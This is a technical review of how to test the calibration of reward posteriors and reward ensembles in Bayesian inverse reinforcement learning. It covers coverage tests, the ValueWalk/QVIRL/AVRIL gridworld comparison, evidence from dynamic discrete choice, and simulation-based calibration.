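# Testing whether learned reward posteriors and reward ensembles are calibrated

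## Reward uncertainty and what it means for it to be calibrated

Reward learning infers a reward function, a numerical score for states of the world, from what people do or which outcomes they prefer. Engineers use it when they cannot write down the score themselves. For example, good driving in traffic is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Most methods return a single reward function, but some return a range of candidates with probabilities attached. These let a user make statements such as "with 90% probability, the reward of this state lies between 0.2 and 0.9". Calibration concerns whether anyone should believe the 90%. This question has three parts that are easy to confuse: whether the algorithm computed the probabilities correctly, whether the model behind them is right, and whether a decision based on them is safe.

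### From behaviour to a reward posterior

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to try to infer the reward they were pursuing.

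Many rewards can usually explain an expert's behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give a four-state example in which the expert's preferred action from one state leads at random to any of three states, and a high reward at any one of the three would explain the choice. They therefore compute a probability distribution over rewards instead of picking one. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations.

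That takes a model of how a reward produces behaviour. The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Write $Q^*_R(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, under reward $R$. The probability of a set of demonstrations $D$ is then

$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the demonstrator picks actions at random, and as β grows, the choices become closer to optimal. With two actions whose values differ by 1 and β = 2, the demonstrator takes the better one 88% of the time. The formula also assumes that the demonstrator follows the same policy throughout and is trying to collect reward rather than, say, exploring.

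Preferences need a different likelihood. Suppose a person compares two trajectories, that is, two recorded sequences of states, and let $R(\tau)$ be the sum of rewards along trajectory $\tau$. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the person prefers $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$ with probability

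$$P(\tau_j\succ\tau_i\mid R)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

and multiply over all the compared pairs. Here β measures confidence in the labels. The practical difference between the two formulas is large. The Boltzmann likelihood needs $Q^*_R$, so the computer has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward, while the Bradley-Terry likelihood only needs sums along recordings that already exist.

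Either likelihood goes into Bayes' rule, together with a prior $P(R)$ that states which rewards were plausible before any data came in:

$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

The result is the reward posterior. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior for someone with no opinion about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplace prior where most states should have little reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends for tasks with a few goal states. The choice of prior keeps mattering wherever behaviour doesn't determine the reward, unlike in many statistical problems, where the data soon outweigh the prior.

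### Rewards need a fixed scale

One kind of openness has to go before an interval on a reward means anything. Multiply every reward by ten and the optimal policy stays the same. The Boltzmann likelihood depends on the reward only through the product $\beta Q^*_R$, so doubling the reward and halving β gives exactly the same probability to every demonstration. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every state raises every Q-value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, and the shift cancels between numerator and denominator. (In the Bradley-Terry formula the shift cancels only when the two trajectories are equally long. Otherwise a positive constant favours the longer one.)

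The statement "the reward of this state is 0.7" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. Brown and colleagues, whose rewards are weighted sums of features, scale the weight vector to length one. Anyone who then checks an interval against the ground-truth reward, the one that generated the data, must first normalise that reward the same way. Fixing β instead makes the units depend on a guess. If the demonstrator's β is 4 and the analyst assumes 2, the best-fitting rewards will be about twice as large as they should be, and an interval can miss the true reward for that reason alone, even if every state is ranked correctly.

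### Samples, fitted distributions and ensembles

Almost no reward posterior has a closed formula, and the methods that stand in for one return rather different objects.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts at a random reward vector on a grid. At each step it proposes a neighbouring vector, checks whether the current policy is still optimal there, updates the policy if not, and accepts the move with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posterior densities. $P(D)$ cancels in this ratio, so it doesn't have to be computed. If the chain runs for long enough, which can take a very long time in high dimensions, it visits each region of reward space in proportion to that region's posterior probability. A 90% credible interval is then the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the samples.

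Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a family the analyst chooses in advance, often Gaussians. An optimiser adjusts the distribution's parameters until it explains the data well without straying far from the prior. This is much faster than MCMC, but the true posterior may not resemble any member of the family, and more computing does not fix that. Shortcuts in the method can add further error. Bajgar and colleagues argue that an earlier variational method, by Chan and van der Schaar, ties its rewards to one point estimate of the Q-function, which makes the posterior variance far too small.

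To build a reward ensemble, an engineer trains several reward models on the same task with different random seeds or data, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. An ensemble is the easiest of these methods to run, but it has the loosest link to a posterior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes an ensemble as an average of point masses, one at each locally best setting of the network's parameters. Each training run finds a peak of the posterior, but doesn't measure how wide that peak is or how much probability lies under it compared with other peaks. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for El Niño forecasts, reports that ensembles do not converge to the true posterior even with infinitely many members.

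Linear models are an exception. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) reports that their ensemble members do follow the posterior, but this cannot hold for every way of training them. If a linear reward model's loss has a single minimum and the model is trained to convergence on the same data with twenty seeds, all twenty runs end at the same weights, so their disagreement is zero however few labels there were.

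Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, take the more favourable view that deep ensembles are a compelling approximation to Bayesian averaging. Members that land in separate basins can represent more of the posterior than a method that explores one basin thoroughly. This seems right for predictions, where ensembles often beat variational methods, but it doesn't justify reading a 90% interval off the ensemble's spread. Five members don't define an obvious 90% interval. Even if they were perfect posterior samples, the range from lowest to highest would contain the truth only four times in six, or 67% of the time.

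The uncertainty an ensemble captures also depends on how its members differ. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates variability from training, variability from having a finite dataset, and error from a model class that doesn't contain the truth. Training members on one dataset with different seeds captures only the training variability, and resampling the data adds some of the finite-data variability. Neither changes the model class, which all the members share.

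### Calibration on average, and at one true reward

A method is calibrated if the statements it makes with 90% confidence are true 90% of the time, those it makes with 50% confidence are true half the time, and so on at every level. For a reward posterior, these statements are credible intervals for a quantity such as the reward of a state or the return of a policy. Coverage is the share of repeated trials in which the interval contains the true value, so it depends on what the trials repeat.

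One can keep a single ground-truth reward $R$, generate fresh demonstrations from it again and again, and count. Call the resulting coverage $c(R)$. Or one can draw a new reward from the prior for every trial, generate demonstrations from that reward, and count over all the trials together. Exact Bayesian inference guarantees the average:

$$\int c(R)\,P(R)\,dR = 0.9$$

The proof uses the fact that drawing a reward from the prior and then demonstrations from that reward gives the same joint distribution as drawing the demonstrations first and then a reward from the posterior. In the second order, the interval holds 90% of the posterior by construction, whatever the demonstrations, so the reward lands inside it 90% of the time. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* (Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues, 2004), a note by particle physicists, proves the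 same theorem for upper limits on the rate of a process. Recent applied work often uses "calibration" to mean this average coverage. For example, *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) defines calibration as intervals whose coverage matches the stated level over data simulated from the prior.

No such guarantee exists for $c(R)$ at a particular reward. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, say so directly, and a toy model shows how far apart the two can be. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use a single unknown number with a standard normal prior and one observation of it with standard normal noise. Treat the number as the reward of one state. The exact 90% interval is half the observation, plus or minus 1.16, and its coverage at a fixed true value follows from the normal distribution:

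| True reward | Coverage of the exact 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |

The posterior is working correctly. The prior pulls every estimate towards zero, which raises coverage when the true value is near zero and lowers it when the true value is far from zero. Coverage still averages 90% because the prior makes distant values rare. The intervals are most likely to miss the true value for people with unusual preferences.

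Heinrich and colleagues note that in some problems a 95% credible interval can have zero coverage at some true values. Such a case is easy to construct in inverse reinforcement learning. If a state is unreachable from every state in the demonstrations, and the prior treats states independently, the demonstrations carry no information about that state's reward. The posterior then equals the prior, and a 90% credible interval is the middle 90% of the prior in every trial. Coverage is 100% if the true reward lies inside that interval and zero if it lies outside, no matter how many more demonstrations of the same kind are added.

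The two notions agree in some simpler problems. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) cites results that, with large samples and a regular model, credible intervals approach their stated coverage at every parameter value. In a small demonstration in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), 95% intervals missed the true value in about 5% of 1,000 trials, with the true value varying between trials. A rerun generated 1,000 new datasets for each of 20 true values that had been missed. For each value, between 37 and 54 of the 1,000 intervals missed, close to the 50 expected. Reward learning cannot rely on this agreement, because large samples help only with what the data can eventually determine.

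A system that serves one person faces one fixed reward, so its user would arguably like to know the fixed-reward figure. The Bayesian method instead guarantees calibration on average over a population of users whose rewards resemble draws from the prior. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a method can meet it without learning anything. A method that ignores the demonstrations and always reports the middle 90% of the prior is perfectly calibrated on average. Intervals therefore need to be narrow enough to use as well as calibrated.

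### Four ways for a stated 90% to be wrong

The averaging theorem relies on four conditions, any of which can fail: the posterior is exact, the true reward is drawn from the prior, the demonstrator behaves according to the likelihood, and the reward class contains the true reward.

The algorithm may fail to recover the intended posterior because a Markov chain stopped too early, a Gaussian was used to approximate a posterior with two peaks, or the code had a sign error. Simulation-based calibration can detect such failures by checking the ranks of true rewards among posterior samples. Because it draws its test data from the assumed model, it can't show whether that model fits real people, as Talts and colleagues explicitly acknowledge.

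If the prior is wrong, true rewards are distributed differently from what the analyst expected, so averaging coverage over the prior gives those rewards the wrong weights. In the toy model above, intervals would contain the true reward about 63% of the time for a population whose true rewards cluster around 2. Coverage tests against a known reward can detect this fault, provided the experimenter draws that reward from a source other than the prior.

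People also plan badly, get tired, explore and misread the situation, and the Boltzmann formula includes none of this. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) explains, for medical data, that the posterior under a misspecified model accounts for uncertainty about the wrong model's parameters and so guarantees no particular coverage. Predictive checks on held-out demonstrations can detect a wrong demonstrator model when it also predicts the wrong actions. These checks require only more behaviour, not a known reward.

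The last fault is a reward class that omits the true reward. If the model is a weighted sum of features and the person cares about something that no feature records, no weights are right. More data narrows the posterior around the best available wrong answer, so the estimate looks better but the fault remains. Comparing bounds on return or policy loss with the ground-truth score can detect this fault. Policy loss is the return of the optimal policy minus that of the policy being evaluated, both under the same reward.

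Safety depends on policy loss, and the calibration of the reward across states can be a poor guide to that loss. If an interval misses the true reward in a state that no sensible policy visits, the error does not increase policy loss. More seriously, a planner steers toward states with high estimated reward, and the errors of an approximate or misspecified posterior may be concentrated in those states even when coverage over all states looks fine. An exact posterior under a correct model avoids this problem on average, because the planner's choice depends only on the demonstrations and the 90% coverage already holds given the demonstrations.

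The faults can also cancel. If an algorithm makes intervals too narrow and a prior makes them too wide, coverage may be exactly 90% on one set of tasks but not on another.

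## Coverage tests against a known reward

Experimenters can't observe a real person's reward function, so they can't check a learner's intervals against it directly. In a coverage test, they instead choose a reward, simulate a person who pursues it, give the resulting behaviour to the learner, and check whether the learner's intervals contain the chosen reward.

### The procedure

For intervals with a nominal level (the level the method states) of 90%, the test runs as follows:

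1. Draw a ground-truth reward, either from the learner's prior or from another source, and normalise it the way the learner does.
2. Simulate a demonstrator who pursues this reward, and record the states and actions.
3. Give the learner the demonstrations and the environment, but not the reward, and run the inference.
4. Form the 90% interval from the posterior.
5. Record a hit if the interval contains the true value and a miss if it doesn't.
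6. Repeat with a new reward and new demonstrations, then divide the hits by the number of trials.

In *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets*, Lee, Nicholls and Ryder (2018) run this coverage test for approximate posteriors in general, drawing parameters from the prior and data from the assumed likelihood. Under those conditions, 90% credible sets from an exact posterior must contain the true parameters 90% of the time on average, so a clear shortfall means that the computation went wrong. Lee and colleagues say that they measure the error from approximation and do not test whether the model fits.

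Steps 1 and 2 can be changed to test other things. Drawing rewards from outside the prior also tests the prior, and using a demonstrator who doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula also tests the likelihood. Keeping one reward for all trials and varying only the demonstrations measures the fixed-reward coverage described in the previous section.

### State rewards, joint regions and returns

Most tests check coverage one state at a time, because intervals for a single state's reward are easy to form. A joint region is harder to construct because it is a set of whole reward functions, and it covers the truth only if it contains the true reward of every state at once. Combining 90% intervals for single states doesn't give a joint region with 90% coverage. If 64 states had independent 90% intervals, all 64 would contain the true reward in about 0.1% of trials.

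The usual construction is an ellipsoid. Let $\bar R$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the posterior samples over $K$ states. The 90% region contains every $R$ with

$$(R-\bar R)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(R-\bar R)\le \chi^2_{0.9}(K)$$

where the right-hand side is the 90th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. This works if the posterior is roughly Gaussian. Norets and Shimizu (2022), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the same formula for a joint region over choice probabilities.

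A policy's return is a weighted sum of state rewards, so an interval on it depends on how the errors in different states are correlated. Suppose a policy passes through ten states, each with a posterior standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. A method that gets each state's mean and variance right but treats the states as independent will pass the single-state test. However, it will compute a standard deviation of 3.2 for the sum instead of 9.5, and its 90% intervals on the return will contain the truth only 41% of the time. Ignoring negative correlations makes the intervals too wide. For example, if the demonstrations show only that two states are worth visiting as a pair, the posterior is much less uncertain about the sum of their rewards than about either reward alone.

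A method can also have poor coverage of the parameters but adequate coverage of quantities computed from them. *Reinforcement Learning for Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2025), which concerns surveys that recruit people through their social networks, tested joint 95% regions over 250 simulations. For one approximate Bayesian method, coverage of the network parameters fell from 0.950 on sparse networks to 0.393 on dense ones. Its intervals for average population characteristics still reached the nominal level when coverage was averaged over the network settings. Those intervals were projections of a joint region, which makes them wide, so they can contain the true value despite large errors.

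Coverage doesn't always depend on which quantity is tested. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares coverage for single Q-values, state values and the overall value in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes the rewards. In the settings where coverage came close to 95%, it did for all of these quantities. The amount of data mattered more. With a large state space, exact tabular updates reached the nominal level at 50,000 observations, while approximate updates seemed to need about ten million.

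### How many trials the test needs

If the trials are independent and the true coverage is $p$, the observed coverage after $M$ trials has standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

With 100 trials and a true coverage of 95%, the standard error of the measured coverage is 2.2 percentage points. A calibrated method will therefore often score between 91% and 99%, and a method whose true coverage is 91% will score 95% or better in about one run out of ten. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 475 trials, and reducing it to half a point takes 1,900. Every trial needs its own posterior, so tests of slow MCMC methods tend to be small.

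A hundred trials are still enough to detect a large coverage failure. *Inference on Optimal Dynamic Policies via Softmax Approximation* (2023) used 100 simulated datasets per setting to test intervals for the value of the best treatment policy, and reported a standard error with each coverage figure. With 10,000 observations, intervals using the recommended smoothing parameter had close to nominal coverage in every setting, while each of two alternatives failed badly in at least one. The settings came from a deliberate search for cases where such intervals fail, which was arguably more useful than running extra trials in an easy case.

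When many intervals are tested at once, some will look bad by luck. *A Bayesian accelerated failure time model for interval censored three-state screening outcomes* (2021), a medical statistics paper, evaluated 48 different 95% intervals with 500 datasets each. Observed coverage below about 0.927 would be suspicious for a single interval, but after a correction for 48 comparisons, coverage as low as 0.908 is still compatible with true coverage of 0.95.

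It is tempting to multiply the sample size by counting states. A hundred gridworlds of 64 states each give 6,400 hits and misses, but the intervals in one gridworld all come from the same few demonstrations and the same inference run. As an extreme case, take a reward that is one unknown weight times a known positive feature of each state. Every state's interval is then the interval on the weight, rescaled. All 64 hit together or miss together, so the gridworld supplies one trial. More generally, if hits in the same world have correlation $\rho$, then with $n$ worlds of $m$ states the standard error becomes

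$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

With 100 worlds, 64 states per world and 90% coverage, a correlation of 0.1 between coverage outcomes in the same world raises the standard error of the coverage estimate from 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. The simple remedy is to compute one coverage fraction per world and take the standard error across worlds.

### Correct coverage from a method that learns nothing

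A method that always returns the prior has correct average coverage (see the previous section). So does one that tosses a coin before each trial and returns the exact posterior on heads and the prior on tails. Lee and colleagues prove that any weighted blend of prior and posterior passes tests that compare the true parameter with one draw from each approximate posterior, however many trials the tester runs.

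The table uses the toy model from the previous section, with one unknown reward and one noisy observation of it, to show what to measure besides coverage. The last column is the average log probability density that the method assigns to the true reward.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Interval width | Average log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, unchanged | 90% | 3.29 | −1.42 |
| Exact posterior | 90% | 2.33 | −1.07 |
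| Posterior with half the correct spread | 59% | 1.16 | −1.88 |

Width distinguishes the prior from the exact posterior, but on its own it would favour the overconfident method. Log density ranks all three correctly. It falls when a distribution is too wide, because the density is spread thin, and it falls steeply when a narrow distribution misses the true reward. On average, no method can beat the exact posterior on this measure. Reports should therefore give either width or log density with every coverage figure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does this for simulated preference data. Over 2,000 trials, its 95% confidence intervals had close to nominal coverage for both the model's parameters and the learned reward, and they became shorter as the data grew.

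A wide interval may be correct, though, if the data carry little information about the parameter. In *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets*, Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026) infer the costs of 12 power generators from one day's production schedule, which is much like inferring a reward from behaviour. They simulate the schedule from known costs and first check whether the posterior differs from the prior. The posterior for the cost of each extra megawatt-hour had narrow peaks around the true values, but the posterior for start-up costs stayed nearly as flat as the prior. They attribute this flatness to the schedules, which carry little information about start-up costs. A broken algorithm could also produce a posterior that wide, so to distinguish the two explanations a tester needs a trusted reference posterior or a parameter that the data should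 be informative about.

Lee and colleagues propose another remedy: estimating coverage at the data actually observed, rather than averaging over all possible data. In the toy model, the prior's 90% interval contains the true reward 98% of the time when the observation is 0, 58% when it is 3 and 31% when it is 4, which reveals the lazy method. An exact posterior has 90% coverage at every observation. For realistic problems, they simulate many datasets, record whether each interval contains the true value, and fit a regression that predicts the chance of this from summaries of the data. Alternatively, they keep only the simulated datasets that resemble the real one and reweight them. The regression didn't give sensible answers on their largest problem, where the simulated datasets were all far from the real one. A long set of demonstrations would probably cause the same problem.

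### ValueWalk, QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 gridworlds

The most direct coverage test of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning comes from Bajgar and colleagues. It compares three methods. ValueWalk, an earlier algorithm with the same lead author, is a form of MCMC that samples optimal Q-values and works out the rewards from them, which avoids solving a planning problem at every step. Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), the method the paper introduces, fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the Q-values. It gets the rewards from the Bellman equation,

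$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Bigr]$$

with a Gaussian approximation for the maximum. AVRIL is the earlier variational method by Chan and van der Schaar.

The experiment used 100 random 8×8 gridworlds. In each, an agent can stay or move in four directions, and with probability 0.1 a random action replaces the one it chose. Each state's reward was drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1, which the learner also used as its prior. A simulated demonstrator with rationality coefficient β = 2 supplied five demonstrations of at most five steps. ValueWalk drew 5,000 posterior samples per world as the reference. The table gives means and standard errors over the 100 worlds.

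| Method | State rewards inside 90% intervals | Demonstrator's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | Log density of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.888 ± 0.004 | 0.910 ± 0.003 | −2.432 ± 0.013 |
| QVIRL | 0.901 ± 0.004 | 0.913 ± 0.003 | −2.437 ± 0.009 |
| AVRIL | 0.521 ± 0.006 | 0.727 ± 0.005 | −7.568 ± 0.284 |

AVRIL fails by more than sampling error can explain. QVIRL's coverage on state rewards is almost exactly nominal, while ValueWalk's is about three standard errors low, a small but probably real gap. QVIRL's better coverage doesn't make it more accurate than ValueWalk, the method it approximates, since its errors may happen to offset each other. Two posteriors can evidently have near-perfect coverage and still be quite different distributions. QVIRL's predicted action probabilities differ from ValueWalk's by an average total variation distance of 0.207, so the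 two methods can disagree by about 21 percentage points on the probability of some set of actions. AVRIL's average distance from ValueWalk is not much larger, at 0.250.

Dependence between states made little difference to the standard errors here. For state rewards, Bajgar and colleagues found standard errors of 0.004, 0.004 and 0.006 across worlds, the same as if all 6,400 states were independent. Each state had its own independent reward, and the demonstrations could reach at most 25 of the 64 states, so most hits were largely unrelated. Hits would be more dependent on one another if the rewards were built from a few shared features.

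The same sparse data make the test easier than it looks. If the prior's spread is a standard deviation of 3, which fits the paper's notation elsewhere, a method that returned the prior would score about −2.52 on log density per state. ValueWalk's −2.43 is only slightly better, a gain equal to making every interval 8% narrower. The correct posterior was close to the prior in most states, and the prior has 90% coverage without any learning. QVIRL did learn something, because a policy based on its average reward earned 70.8 (ValueWalk's earned 75.4) on a scale where a random policy earns 0 and the best policy 100. But its coverage figure is weak evidence of how it would do with enough data to move most of the posterior away from the prior.

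The demonstrator chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, as the learner's model assumed, and the learner knew both β and the environment's dynamics. The 0.901 is therefore evidence about QVIRL's computation but not about its reliability with people.

The learner's prior differs slightly from the distribution of the true rewards. After drawing the rewards, Bajgar and colleagues made the best 10% of states and a random selection of others terminal, so that episodes end there. The learner knew which states were terminal but used the same prior for all states, which underestimates rewards in terminal states and overestimates them elsewhere. A method that returned this prior unchanged as its posterior would cover the true reward in only about half of the best states and 94% of the others, for an average of 90%. The published coverage is averaged over all states, so it might not reveal a shortfall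 in the best states, which matter most to a planner.

The returns also suggest possible miscalibration. The return of ValueWalk's policy averaged 112.1 over its own posterior samples, but the policy earned only 75.4 under the true reward. With exact inference and a correct prior, the two would agree on average in raw units. The gap isn't proof of miscalibration, because the paper rescales returns by the true reward's range in each world, which can separate the averages. The mismatched prior may also contribute. An agent that settles in an ordinary state collects its reward at every step, so slightly overestimating the reward of such states adds up. A coverage count for intervals on return would have settled whether they were calibrated.

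### Why AVRIL's intervals are too narrow

AVRIL trains two neural networks. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state, and the other outputs a single estimate of the Q-function. This estimate implies one reward for each state and action through the Bellman equation. A penalty with weight λ pulls the reward distribution towards the implied reward.

The flaw shows up in a stripped-down case with one state that the demonstrations say nothing about. Let the prior have variance $\sigma_0^2$, and let the Q-estimate imply a reward equal to the prior mean. AVRIL chooses the variance $s^2$ to balance closeness to the prior against λ times the log density at the implied reward. Apart from constants, it minimises

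$$\frac{s^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-(1-\lambda)\ln s$$

For λ below 1, the minimum is at $s^2=(1-\lambda)\sigma_0^2$, and for λ at or above 1, the variance is zero. The correct variance is $\sigma_0^2$, because nothing has been learned about this state. The formula doesn't include the number of demonstrations, so the tuning parameter λ sets the width of the interval. A correct posterior would allow for every Q-function that fits the behaviour.

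Bajgar and colleagues saw this sensitivity in a 3×3 gridworld. With λ = 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where MCMC gave values between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, it fell below 0.001 in eight states, and with λ = 0.1, the posterior was essentially the same as the prior. The standard deviation can collapse at λ well below 1 because several actions can add a penalty for the same state. Bajgar and colleagues note that the original AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing λ.

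The log density of −7.57 in the larger test points to the same uneven collapse in variance. If every AVRIL interval had been too narrow by a single factor, 52% coverage would imply a factor of about 2.3 and a log density near −4. The much lower score means that AVRIL's variances for some states were tiny and its estimates there missed by many standard deviations.

The comparison behind these figures favoured AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues extended AVRIL to use the known dynamics and chose the λ that brought its posterior closest to ValueWalk's on 10 held-out gridworlds. Ordinary users would have no reference posterior to tune against, since people turn to variational methods when MCMC is too slow. Tuning λ for coverage instead wouldn't help, because a small enough λ returns the prior, which has perfect average coverage.

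### Evidence from dynamic discrete choice

Coverage counts like these are hard to find elsewhere in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. But economists have been inferring rewards from behaviour since the 1980s, in a field called dynamic discrete choice, and they care a lot about intervals. Their standard model adds a random shock to the value of each action, and the agent sees the shocks and picks the action with the highest total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have the same softmax form as those of the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. One difference is that $Q^*_R$ assumes optimal actions after the current one, while the economists' agent takes its future shocks into account.

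van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a result that bears directly on what to test. Take any function $c(s)$ of the state and add $c(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$ to the reward. The agent behaves exactly as before, so no amount of data can tell the two rewards apart. But the change raises the return of every policy by the same amount, the average of $c$ over starting states, and it cancels when one compares two policies. The difference in return between two policies is therefore something the data can determine, even though the reward isn't. One can compute it by using the logarithm of the observed action probabilities as if it were the reward. This holds only for the discount factor and dynamics under which the agent acted. An interval on such a difference can tighten around the truth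 as data accumulate, while an interval on a state's reward may depend on the prior forever.

They then tested 95% confidence intervals on policy values in a simulated problem with two continuous state variables and four actions. Each figure is the coverage at a fixed true reward, estimated from 300 datasets with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

| Trajectories per dataset | Value of a fixed policy | Value of a re-optimised policy |
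|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.937 | 0.900 |
| 5,000 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| 10,000 | 0.970 | 0.943 |

The 0.900 and the two values of 0.913 are real shortfalls, while the figures for 10,000 trajectories are compatible with 95%. Re-optimised policies are harder because the policy depends on the estimated reward. The intervals rely on a correction for bias. Without it, the estimate for the re-optimised policy at 10,000 trajectories was off by 0.064, more than twice its standard deviation of 0.029. An interval of the usual width around that estimate would contain the true value about 40% of the time, compared with about 52% at 2,500 trajectories. Coverage would get worse with more data because the spread shrinks faster than the bias. A reward posterior that narrows around a slightly wrong centre could lose coverage in the same way.

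Norets and Shimizu study quantities that the data cannot determine. They let the shocks follow a flexible mixture of Gumbel distributions, so many combinations of reward and shock distribution fit the same choices. They cite a result by Moon and Schorfheide that ordinary credible intervals are then too small to give coverage at every true value. Because the data do determine the choice probabilities, Norets and Shimizu instead form an ellipsoid of plausible choice probabilities, keep every posterior sample whose probabilities fall inside it, and report the lowest and highest value of the quantity of interest among those samples. With enough data, the exact version of this range contains the truth at least as often as stated, whatever the shape of the prior. The range is wider than an ordinary credible interval, and a finite set of samples can still miss its edges.

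One study checks its method without repeated trials. It uses a classic model of when to replace a bus engine, computes the true choice probabilities at each of 90 mileage levels, and feeds these to the algorithm as if they were observed frequencies. This removes sampling noise, and the set of parameters that fit the probabilities is known from earlier work. As the nominal number of observations rose from 3 to 10 per mileage level, the posterior concentrated more on that set, and the Markov chain moved across it repeatedly. Such a check needs only a few inference runs and can reveal a sampler that gets stuck in one region of the possible rewards, but it doesn't measure the coverage rate.

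## Simulation-based calibration of reward inference

Simulation-based calibration records where the true value falls among the posterior samples, not just whether it falls inside one interval, as a coverage count does. This tests intervals of every level at once and often shows how the posterior is wrong. Talts and colleagues developed the test for Bayesian software in general, but it applies to any reward-learning method that can produce posterior samples.

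### The algorithm and the proof

One round of the test, written for rewards, has four steps:

1. Draw a reward $\tilde R$ from the learner's prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations $D$ from $\tilde R$, using the demonstrator model that the learner assumes.
3. Run the inference on $D$ and draw $L$ samples $R_1,\dots,R_L$ from the posterior it returns.
4. Take a test quantity $f$, which is a single number computed from a reward, such as the reward of one state. Count the samples in which it is smaller than in the true reward:

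$$r=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}\bigl[f(R_l)<f(\tilde R)\bigr]$$

This count, which lies between 0 and $L$, is the rank of the true reward. The tester runs many rounds and plots a histogram of the ranks. If the inference is exact, all $L+1$ ranks are equally likely, so the histogram should be flat apart from noise.

As in the proof for average coverage, one can treat the demonstrations as drawn first and the true reward as drawn afterwards from the posterior. Given $D$, the true reward is therefore one more posterior draw, just like $R_1,\dots,R_L$. These $L+1$ rewards are exchangeable, which means that relabelling them changes no probability. If no two of them tie on $f$, the true reward is equally likely to take any place when they are sorted, and each rank has probability $1/(L+1)$. Talts and colleagues reach the same answer by calculation. Let $p$ be the posterior probability of a value below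 the true one. Given $p$, the rank is binomial, and $p$ itself is uniform between 0 and 1, so

$$P(r)=\int_0^1\binom{L}{r}p^r(1-p)^{L-r}\,dp=\frac{1}{L+1}$$

A single round can mislead. In the toy model with a standard normal prior and standard normal noise, suppose the true value is 0 and the observation happens to be 2.1. The exact posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the truth lies 1.5 standard deviations away. Code that mistakenly sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.2, and appears to recover the truth better. (Talts and colleagues, whose example this is, print different standard deviations, but the comparison comes out the same way.)

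### Reading the histogram

Take 1,000 simulations with 99 posterior samples each. There are 100 possible ranks, which fit into 20 bins of five. Each bin should receive 50 ranks, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000\times 0.05\times 0.95}\approx 6.9$$

About 99% of the counts from an exact method lie between 33 and 69. With 20 bins, an exact method still has roughly an 18% chance of at least one count outside this band, so a lone stray bin means little. A pattern across neighbouring bins is much better evidence, and each common fault has its own pattern:

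| Shape | Fault in the posterior |
|---|---|
| U-shape, with too many ranks at both ends | Too narrow |
| Hump in the middle | Too wide |
| Slope rising towards high ranks | Samples too low |
| Slope falling towards high ranks | Samples too high |
| Spikes at the outermost ranks | Correlated samples |

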